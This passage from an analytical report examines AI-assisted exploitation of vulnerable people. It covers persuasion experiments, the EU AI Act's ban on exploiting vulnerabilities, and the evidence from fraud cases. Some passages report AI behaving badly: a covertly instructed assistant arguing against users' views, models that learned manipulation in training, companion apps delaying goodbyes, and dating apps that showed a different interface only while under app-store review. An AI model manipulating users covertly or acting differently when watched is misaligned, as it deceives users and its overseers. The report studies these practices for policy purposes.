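This matters for romance fraud, because a new admirer who wrote 300 words in a second would obviously not be human. A scammer who wants an LLM to pass as human has to slow it down, which removes the advantage that let it beat the debaters. But the slowed AI still tied with some of the best debaters in the world, and moved opinions about twice as far as randomly chosen online workers did. Most scam workers are probably closer in skill to those online workers than to champion debaters, although arguing about policy is a poor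 test of the ability to fake affection.

In a further experiment with real money, participants talked with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is based on this result.

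The donation test was designed to measure honest persuasion. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and the charity is real. The test doesn't show whether AI would be equally good at raising money with lies, but the opinion experiments give some reason for concern. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no link between how many false claims a persuader made and whether people felt lied to.

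The effects faded over time. In follow-ups five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI or the canvassers about the charity were no more likely than the control group to give more when asked again after about four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

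In Hackenburg's experiments, participants had agreed to discuss the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that could try to persuade people only when an opportunity arose. They built a general-purpose assistant and paid registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

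For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other groups used the unmodified assistant. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

The researchers estimated how many people each method would persuade to switch sides in a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment. The estimate was 21 in every 100 for the open conversation and about one in every 100 for eight weeks of covert persuasion. The 95% confidence interval for covert persuasion ran from −1.6 to 3.7, so its true effect on such a vote could be zero. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, showed a small effect that was barely distinguishable from chance.

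One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because even among people who did receive a covert argument, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations.

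Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. Hackenburg's follow-up suggests that some of the 21 points would also have faded. The covert effect was larger among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, although those people may differ in other ways.

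The two methods differed in how much time was spent on the subject and who chose it, as well as in whether the persuader hid its aim, so the results don't show that hidden manipulation is weak and open persuasion is strong. Ruth's engineer hides his motive, but he brings up money when he chooses and keeps returning to it, rather than waiting for her to mention hospital bills. In that respect his letters are closer to the open conversation.

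The one-point result is more relevant to a company that secretly tells a general assistant to promote something. The assistant may have few chances to do so, and users may notice. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased, and less willing to keep using it. A customer-service chatbot can influence users' choices more easily. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the airline passenger had already asked whether to take the voucher or the refund, so the assistant could try to influence that choice in its first reply.

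### What carries over to real victims

None of these experiments compared vulnerable people with otherwise similar people who weren't vulnerable. For good ethical reasons, Gressel and colleagues screened their volunteers for severe distress, which would have excluded some of the people scammers most want to find. They argue that real victims might be easier to deceive because the volunteers were probably more familiar with technology than typical targets. That is plausible, but AI's added effect is the difference between its effect and a human's, so AI would add nothing to the trust of a lonely widower who would trust either one completely.

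Hackenburg and colleagues offer a little evidence on this gap. The AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the policy and 5.4 among those who knew more. Someone who knows nothing about cryptocurrency might be in a similar position when a fake adviser explains it, although not knowing about a policy isn't a vulnerability in the narrow sense.

The stakes were also tiny. A person may install a free app to be polite, or give away 20 pence of a bonus they didn't have an hour earlier, and still refuse to send anyone their savings. Neither the ratio of 46% to 18% nor the threefold difference in donations can be applied to losses, because people may resist a large request in ways they wouldn't resist a small one.

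That the effects fade is less reassuring for fraud than for politics. A campaign that changes a voter's mind in May needs the change to last until November, while a scammer only has to keep the victim convinced until the victim sends the money, and can keep writing until then. Victims who see through the persona a week later rarely get their money back.

The experiments best support the claim that an LLM can replace an ordinary human persuader in text without losing effectiveness. Gressel's volunteers trusted the LLM more than a briefly trained person, the automated emails matched those of experts, and the slowed AI matched champion debaters. Matching a human may be enough for a syndicate if the LLM also lets each worker hold more conversations. Suppose a worker can keep up 20 conversations and one target in 50 pays, for an average of 0.4 victims. If an LLM lets her keep up 60 but makes her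 a little less convincing, so that only one target in 75 pays, she averages 0.8 victims, twice as many.

Nobody can ethically run that experiment on real victims, but the syndicates may already have the data. Some keep daily records of staff, targets and payments, as the Date Bait network did. If police seized such records from a compound where some teams started using an LLM months before others, researchers could compare how each team's takings changed. This would still be weaker evidence than randomly assigning the LLM to teams, because managers might have given it to their best teams first.

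## The European Union's ban on AI that exploits vulnerabilities

Experiments can show how well AI persuades people in general, but a regulator needs a definition it can apply to decide whether a particular product breaks the law. The European Union's 2024 AI Act contains one. Article 5 bans several practices outright, including AI that exploits vulnerabilities, which is listed under point (b).

### What a regulator has to prove

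According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban covers AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

1. Somebody placed the AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour.
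4. The distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

These conditions resemble the four things an accuser had to show about Ruth, but the ban can also cover abuse that brings the abuser no gain, such as using a chatbot to torment elderly widows for fun.

The ban applies to companies that supply an AI system and to those who use it, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that "use" includes misuse. Purely personal, non-professional use is exempt, but someone who makes a living from fraud could hardly rely on that exemption. The ban may not cover a fraudster who writes his own lies and has a chatbot translate them, because the system itself has to exploit the vulnerability.

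The ban applies only if the person is easier to exploit because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Dutch law firm Holla writes in *The AI Act explained ban on the exploitation of vulnerabilities* that "specific" refers to group characteristics such as poverty or refugee status. Temporary conditions such as unemployment or debt can also count.

The Commission defines **material distortion** in its guidance on point (a), the neighbouring ban on manipulation, as a substantial influence that leads people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made. It suggests borrowing from EU consumer law, under which an authority need only show that a practice was likely to affect a decision. If regulators follow that suggestion, a company's instructions to its chatbot could be strong evidence even without a victim's account.

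The ban covers AI that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, so a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. But the Act doesn't specify how much financial harm counts as significant. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the bans, says the Commission will watch how national authorities interpret the threshold. A companion app that delays a user's goodbye by 80 seconds would almost certainly fall below it.

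The review adds that fraud cases require a plausible causal link between the loss and the use of the AI system. Showing this link is easier than showing that AI made the fraud more effective, because the link seems to exist even if the fraudster could have done as well without AI.

### Loneliness, grief and addiction

The list leaves out some of the vulnerabilities that fraudsters exploit most. Holla says that general human emotions such as loneliness are usually outside the ban. Grief probably is too, since anyone can be bereaved and bereavement isn't a social or economic position.

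The ban might still cover Ruth because she is seventy-four. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives AI systems that target older people with scams as an example of a banned practice. But the man searched for widows, not old people. If he sent the same letters to a widow of forty-five, point (b) would probably not protect her, even though he used her grief in the same way. To apply point (b) to Ruth's case, a regulator would have to show that the letters worked because of her age.

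Addiction is harder to fit into the Act's categories. A lawyer could argue that a severe gambling disorder counts as a disability, or that the gambler's debts count as an economic situation. The man who sued Sky Betting and Gaming might have tried both arguments if the Act had existed then and applied in Britain.

Point (a) fills part of this gap. It bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads to a decision that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The victim doesn't have to belong to any group, so both widows could be covered. Point (b), on the other hand, requires no deception. (The Bundesnetzagentur's guide lists the conditions of point (a) under both bans, apparently by mistake.)

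The guidelines, the German guide, Holla and the Commission's review give examples on both sides of the line:

| Example | Likely position |
|---|---|
| An AI toy encourages children to complete dangerous challenges | Banned under (b), because of the children's age |
| A prediction model aims loan advertisements at poor neighbourhoods | Banned under (b) if significant harm is likely |
| A chatbot imitates a relative's voice to commit a scam | Banned under (a) if it causes significant harm |
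| People with a disability can't use an AI system | Outside (b), because the system doesn't exploit the disability |
| A chatbot sometimes gets facts wrong, despite warnings and safeguards | Usually outside (a), because the errors are incidental |
| An image generator makes nude pictures of real people | Outside both, but now under a separate ban |

The last entry reflects the Commission's view that these image generators don't manipulate victims into harmful behaviour. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore added bans on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. In a blackmail case, a regulator can now act on the forgery itself without proving that anyone exploited the teenager. The exemption for personal use might still cover schoolchildren who make such images,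 like those in Almendralejo, but it wouldn't cover the company that supplied the app.

### What "objective or effect" means for direction

The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator doesn't have to prove intent. The guidelines say this explicitly about point (a), and point (b) contains the same words. The guidelines also cover systems that learn to manipulate during training without the provider intending it, as Williams and colleagues' models did.

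The ban therefore covers both directed use and undirected exploitation. It can also cover a company that never checked how its product affected vulnerable people. Under point (a), the European Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce any significant harm that was reasonably likely, so a regulator can give more weight to a company's precautions than to its intentions.

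This is sensible for a law meant to protect people, since Ruth loses the same money either way. But if a regulator finds only a harmful effect, the ruling doesn't establish that a person decided to influence anyone.

### A loan chatbot under the test

Suppose an Irish company offers Tideover, an app for people who are behind on their rent. Its chatbot helps them plan payments and can arrange loans, on which the company earns a commission. The company trains the chatbot to arrange more loans. After a few months, the chatbot makes most of its loan offers on the evening before rent is due. One user, Declan, borrows €400.

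It is easy to establish that an AI system is involved, because the company built the chatbot and offers it to people in Ireland. This is true even if the chatbot runs on another company's language model.

Declan's debt probably counts as an economic situation. The regulator also has to show that the chatbot exploits the debt, and a list of users who owe money isn't enough to show that. The timing of the chatbot's offers is good evidence, and the evidence would be stronger if the chatbot stopped timing them this way once users had caught up with their rent.

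Material distortion is the hardest part. Suppose a trial with random assignment finds that 12% of users accept a loan offered the evening before rent is due, compared with 4% at other times. That difference alone wouldn't prove distortion, because an honest offer can also be more welcome when someone needs money, and the guidelines leave lawful persuasion outside the ban. The answer would partly depend on what the messages say. The company has a good defence if the chatbot shows the full cost and mentions that Declan could ask his landlord for more time. Its defence is much weaker if the chatbot says he could be on the street by the weekend, when no landlord could lawfully evict him that fast. The false threat might also bring the chatbot under point (a).

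A single €40 fee is unlikely to count as significant harm. But if borrowers typically can't repay and instead renew the loan every month, Declan will pay €480 in fees in a year and still owe the original €400. A regulator could reasonably call that significant for someone who was already behind on his rent. The company might reply that he would otherwise have gone to a more expensive lender, and the regulator would then need evidence about what similar people do without the app.

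On these facts, Tideover could break the ban even though nobody at the company chose the timing. Its use is also directed if the company ran the trial, saw the result and kept the timing. If the regulator ran the trial after a complaint, Tideover could be just as illegal without being directed use.

### When enforcement began

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but sources disagree about when authorities could start to enforce them. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2025. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reported in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Commission's guidelines gave the same date, but the firm doubted that the date was correct.

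The Act's timetable supports the law firm. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for the parts it lists separately. The chapter on penalties is listed with a date of 2 August 2025, which probably explains the confusion, but that date was meant to give countries time to write their rules on fines. The chapter that gives authorities their powers to investigate isn't listed, so the general date applies. In May 2026, the European Commission confirmed in its review that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026 and said that countries were still designating their authorities.

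For 18 months, the bans were law but authorities had no powers under the Act to enforce them. Some small websites nevertheless claim that authorities have already imposed fines. A fine dated before August 2026 is very unlikely to be real, and a later one needs confirmation from the Commission or a national authority. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action over the banned practices.

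A company that breaks the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office investigates most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms. It would therefore handle a case in Europe about Meta's chatbots or how Meta chooses advertisements. National authorities would handle cases about most companion apps that run on another company's model, and about fraudsters who misuse a chatbot.

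A country can also divide enforcement among its own authorities. Under a bill Ireland published in February 2026, the central bank would enforce the bans for the financial services it regulates, which might include Tideover. Other authorities would cover employment and online platforms.

### What rulings can and can't show

If no ruling has appeared by the end of 2026, that will be very weak evidence that nobody uses AI in this way. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a ruling by then if the practice is widespread, and no chance if it doesn't exist. Someone who thought both equally likely should lower their estimate that the practice is widespread from 50% to about 49% if no ruling appears. The 5% is invented, but the real chance is probably small. When a national authority refers a case to the AI Office, the office has up to four months to say whether it will take it. An authority that referred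 a case on the first possible day might not get an answer until 2 December.

Counting reported incidents is not a good substitute. For its review, the Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It selected about 30% for closer analysis, and about two-thirds of those, roughly 750 incidents, either fell under Article 5 or were close enough to check. These include practices other than exploiting vulnerabilities, such as emotion recognition at work. The database draws mainly on news coverage, and the Commission warns that its information is incomplete and not fully verified.

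A ruling against a company could be much stronger evidence than a news report or an outside audit. The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order access to its AI systems. It could learn, for example, whether a companion app's designers instructed it to try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. But a ruling may find only that harm was likely, not that anyone was hurt, and the company can challenge it in court.

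The AI Office must publish its decisions, including the names of the companies and any penalties, but not every decision will be a finding of guilt. A company under investigation can offer to change its product, and the office can make that promise binding and end the case. Such a decision would show that the office had grounds to investigate, but not whether the product had exploited anyone.

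## How strong the evidence is across the cases

Every case must meet the same four requirements: AI was used, a person directed its use, that person exploited a vulnerability, and harm or gain resulted. In the table, "proved" means that a court's finding, a record from the time or several independent witnesses support the point, and that this evidence would be hard to explain away. "Probable" means that the evidence favours the point but a serious alternative explanation remains. "Alleged" means that someone with a stake asserts the point and nobody has tested it. "Unknown" means that the published evidence doesn't settle the point.

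| Case | AI use | Human direction | Vulnerability as the lever | Harm or gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam compounds | Proved: insiders, account records and software agree | Proved: bosses set scripts and quotas | Probable: workers keep lonely, trusting targets | Proved: victims lost large sums |
| False Witness | Proved: account records | Proved: scammers chose to pose as lawyers | Proved: only fraud victims need the offer | Probable: official alerts, but no payment records |
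| Date Bait | Proved: account records | Proved: staff planned each man's "kill value" | Unknown: advertisements sought expensive tastes | Probable: scammers' own figures |
| GTG-15001 dating apps | Proved: account records | Proved: written orders to the personas | Unknown: some users were ill, but the studio may not have used this | Probable: the apps sold coins |
| Family-emergency calls | Alleged: victims recognised a voice | Alleged: depends on the voice being a clone | Unknown: most people would fear for a relative | Probable: complaints report losses |
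| New York indictment | Alleged: prosecutors name no tool | Alleged: no trial yet | Unknown: no sign of it | Alleged: $129 million |
| Forged images in Almendralejo | Proved: court sentences | Alleged: one mother described blackmail | Probable: the targets were schoolgirls | Proved: court sentences |
| Companion apps' farewells | Proved: audit of six apps | Unknown: no company records | Unknown: tests used adults in general | Probable: such replies keep people chatting |
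| Meta's companions and minors | Proved: Meta's own documents | Unknown: evidence of tolerance, not of orders | Unknown: no sign that romance was a way to keep children | Alleged: a state's lawsuit |
| Scam advertisers on Meta's platforms | Proved: Meta's system picks the viewers | Proved: fraudsters pay for sign-ups | Unknown: no data on who sees the scams | Proved: FBI seizure from one fraud |
| Sky Betting's marketing to RTM | Proved, if propensity models count as AI | Unknown: the company may not have known of his problem | Probable: the trial judge linked his responses to his gambling | Proved: the company gained |
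| Reddit experiment | Proved: the researchers' own draft | Proved: they checked each comment | Unknown: users had asked for counterarguments | Alleged: moderators and an outside expert |

No case has "proved" in all four columns. AI use is the easiest point to prove, and the two cases without proof of it both involve imitated voices. Vulnerability is the hardest, with eight "unknown" entries out of twelve.

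In every case where the evidence shows who was in charge, people set the aim, and AI talked to the target, drafted or translated messages, made forgeries or selected who would see an offer. Even the dating apps, where nobody checked the personas' replies, needed a lot of human planning that can't be explained by a chatbot drifting into romance by itself. Anthropic reports that the apps showed a special interface only while an app store was reviewing them, and that the studio could also hide a link to outside payment companies during the review.

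The cases differ in who gives the orders. In the compounds, bosses direct captive workers, who direct the chatbot. Scam advertisers give a goal to a system that another company runs. With the companion apps, it's unclear whether anyone gave an order.

The cases also differ in how much the system does alone, which seems to affect the evidence of vulnerability. A worker who chooses to keep writing to a lonely man can later describe that choice to an interviewer. One worker told Gressel and colleagues about training in how to give targets "emotional value" and in a personality test called the Enneagram, both meant to make targets easier to control. When a model selects the targets, nobody has to put the reason into words. RTM's case is unusual in having evidence of vulnerability, because he could tell a court how the offers had affected him.

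### The argument that the question is settled

The argument has three premises:

1. The occurrence claim is true if directed use has exploited even one vulnerable person.
2. A case counts as such exploitation if it meets the four requirements.
3. False Witness, the fake service for recovering money lost to fraud, meets them.

If all three are true, people already use AI to exploit vulnerable people.

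The first premise only defines an occurrence claim, so a single case is enough to establish the conclusion. One case of someone using a chatbot to commit fraud would hardly justify a new law, and a legislator who wants to know how big the problem is needs evidence for a prevalence claim.

OpenAI notes that scammers used letters and telegrams in the nineteenth century. One could object to the second premise on the grounds that older fraud did the same without AI, but a scam that uses AI is still exploitation with AI, even if the scammer could have taken the same money by letter. Similarly, a burglar who drives to a house has used a car, even if he could have walked.

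The objection is much stronger against the claim that AI added to the effect, and OpenAI provides some evidence for it. In one political influence operation, some posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. AI had generated all of them, so something else must explain the difference. OpenAI thinks it was mainly the popularity of the accounts that posted them, and says that targeted ads seem to have been a key driver of engagement in Date Bait. This doesn't show that AI added nothing, because there was no comparable batch written by people.

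Most of the dispute is about the third premise. One objection is that AI companies report on themselves. OpenAI chose what to publish about False Witness and has an interest in looking vigilant. But there is outside evidence of the fraud. The FBI alert that OpenAI cites dates from August 2025, six months before OpenAI's own account, and the FBI's annual report also describes recovery scams aimed at victims of cryptocurrency fraud. Only the claim that the scammers used ChatGPT depends on OpenAI's word, and the company would have little reason to invent evidence that its product helped rob fraud victims. The claims about the dating apps have less outside support.

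Self-reporting is a bigger problem for claims about how common misuse is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. If a company doubles its number of investigators and then bans twice as many scammers, misuse may not have grown.

The lack of a comparison without AI also weakens claims about how much harm AI adds. Anthropic defines *uplift* as how much more harm people cause with AI than without it, and tries to judge it by speed, scale and depth. But for the dating apps, it published counts of personas, users and messages and did not estimate what the studio could have done with human writers alone.

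Investigators only infer the victims' vulnerability, which is a fair criticism of most of the cases. The inference is stronger in False Witness because the offer itself selects for people who have lost money. Many people probably become more careful after a fraud, but the scam needed only those who still hoped to get their money back quickly, and FBI officials named that desire as one of the things it exploited.

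The evidence of harm is the weakest part, since nobody has published a record of a payment. However, the occurrence claim needs only one victim who paid. Suppose the scammers approached 300 fraud victims and each had an independent 2% chance of paying. The chance that nobody paid would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. (Both numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any scam that reached many people and wasn't hopelessly unconvincing.)

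The conclusion also doesn't depend on False Witness alone. Suppose a sceptic gives it a 90% chance of meeting all four requirements, and gives an 80% chance to the account of Duncan Okindo, the former compound worker who said he had used ChatGPT on people who had already lost money to fraud. If the reasons for doubt are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the two cases meets all four requirements on its own is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2, or 98%. With the other insiders' testimony as well, the evidence settles the occurrence claim by any ordinary standard, though it might not be enough to convict a particular scammer.

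### What the International AI Safety Report found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, supports the occurrence claim but is much more cautious about the other two.

| Finding in February 2026 | Claim it concerns | Effect of later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented | Occurrence | Stronger, with new account records from OpenAI and Anthropic |
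| Systematic data on how common and severe it is are limited | Prevalence | Little change |
| There is limited systematic evidence that real-world AI manipulation is widespread | Prevalence | Little change |
| There is limited systematic evidence that it works better than human-made content in the real world | Added effect | Stronger evidence from experiments, but still little from real victims |

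The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that most of the evidence on criminal use of AI comes from incident databases, and that embarrassment or fear of further harm keeps victims from reporting. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, adds that these databases rely on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations. The twelve cases may well have the same bias, since at least half involve products of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

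Trends in these databases are also hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows a large rise since 2021 in monthly incidents involving AI-generated content. But according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, public attention to AI increases the number of reports, while journalists may lose interest in individual incidents as AI becomes routine. The paper adds that the resulting underreporting is probably a much larger effect.

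One figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does come from a broad survey. About 350 (2.2%) of more than 16,000 people in ten countries said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. This is better evidence of prevalence than any number of news stories, but it also counts images that nobody used for blackmail.

On manipulation, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. That figure may be too low, because AI-generated content is counted only if someone recognises it as such. In another study the report cites, people who had talked with GPT-4o for five minutes thought its text was written by a human 77% of the time.

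It also gives theoretical reasons to expect weaker effects outside the laboratory. One is that distributing a message often costs more than producing it. This is a good reason to doubt that cheap AI text will transform political propaganda, but it applies less to romance fraud, where much of the work is in the weeks of conversation after the first reply, and AI can reduce that work directly.

Evidence published since February has not changed the findings on prevalence much, because neither the FBI's count of AI-related complaints nor Anthropic's figures for the dating apps show how common it is for people to use AI to exploit vulnerable people.

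The finding about AI's added effect has changed more. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviewed experiments in which AI was often at least as persuasive as non-experts and could match experts in writing static text. Hackenburg and colleagues have since shown that AI can be more persuasive than experts in live conversation. But fraud is a different task, and the covert persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested had little effect.

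A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already provided one hint from outside the laboratory. It estimated that AI-written consumer complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than human-written ones. However, the people AI helped to persuade were company employees, not vulnerable customers.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built multi-step tasks that simulate romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, to measure how useful AI is to criminals. It used simulations because real fraudsters hide their work and reports don't always name the model. Such tests can show how much a model would help a fraudster, but not how many fraudsters ask for that help or what their victims lose.

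### Better evidence and its cost in privacy

**Retained recordings** would help most in voice-cloning cases. A phone could record calls from unknown numbers and delete each recording after a day unless the owner reported a fraud. Helen, who was sure she had heard her grandson, would then have a recording to give the police, and investigators could compare it with voice-cloning companies' logs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses using such logs to identify AI-generated content, but warns that the method is hard to scale, can be evaded and poses a risk to privacy.

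The phone would record doctors and employers as well as fraudsters, and some American states require everyone on a call to consent to being recorded. The cloning company's logs would include the private words of customers who use its product because they lost their voice to illness. Those customers would have more privacy if the company kept a digital fingerprint of each clip instead of the audio, but a poor phone line might then prevent a match.

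**Audited access to provider records** would answer the objection that AI companies report on themselves, provided the auditor could also examine accounts that the company hadn't banned. A simple random sample would have to be very large. If an auditor read 3,000 randomly chosen accounts and found no scammers, they could be 95% confident that scammers held less than about 0.1% of all accounts. At a company with 100 million accounts, that could still mean up to about 100,000 scam accounts. An auditor could work more efficiently by sampling heavily among accounts that resemble known scams and lightly among the rest, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

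The audits would also need a standard format. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that public reports on outside audits of leading AI developers are inconsistent and often give little detail about methods. Some records won't exist. Anthropic describes a platform for biology researchers that hid its users' requests by sending them through a service that retains no data, and a scam network could try the same.

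Auditing would seriously intrude on privacy, because auditors would read the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong, including dating-app users who had disclosed an illness. Some of these people never chose to deal with the company. Anthropic says that the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that such traffic contained names and email addresses. Auditors could work inside the company and take away only totals, but someone would still have to read enough to tell fraud from role-play.

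**A common definition for complaint forms** would be cheaper. A form could ask three separate questions:

- Did the offer claim to use AI?
- Did you suspect that AI produced the messages, voice or pictures, and why?
- Has anyone confirmed this, for example from a seized computer or a company's records?

Dennis, who lost money to a fake AI trading site, would say yes only to the first question. Priya, who didn't know that a chatbot had written to her, would still say no to all three, so the form would make the count clearer but would still miss cases like hers. If several countries asked the same questions, researchers could compare the answers. The FBI would lose little by changing its definition now, since it didn't record AI-related complaints in earlier years.

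Forms could also ask about bereavement, debt or illness, which would help fill the biggest gap in the table. But a list of people who have lost money, with the reasons they were easy to deceive, would be valuable to recovery scammers. According to OpenAI, one website linked to False Witness imitated the FBI's complaint centre, and its "file a complaint" button led to a fake Telegram account. These questions should therefore be optional, and agencies should store the answers separately from names and addresses.

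Random samples of fraud cases would provide the best evidence of how often fraud involves AI. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025. Investigators could draw 500 of these complaints at random, whether or not the complaints mentioned AI, and examine each one thoroughly. If they found AI use in 300, the estimate for all the complaints would be 60%, give or take about 4 percentage points.

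AI use is difficult to establish in each case, but scam workers' habits suggest a way to do it. They routinely paste a target's messages into ChatGPT, so a victim could allow AI companies to search their records for sentences she had written. A match would connect her losses to the scammer's instructions to the AI, so one case could provide all four parts of the proof. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, because the scammer might have used another company's model or one running on his own computer.

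Such a search would reveal intimate messages to companies that the victim may never have dealt with. A government could also misuse the tool, for example to find out who had pasted a leaked document into a chatbot. Requiring a court order and the victim's consent for each search would reduce that danger.

Even a perfect sample of complaints leaves out people who never complain. Reaching them would take a household survey that asks about fraud in general before it asks about AI. Some victims have hidden their losses from their families, and many of them might not tell an interviewer either.
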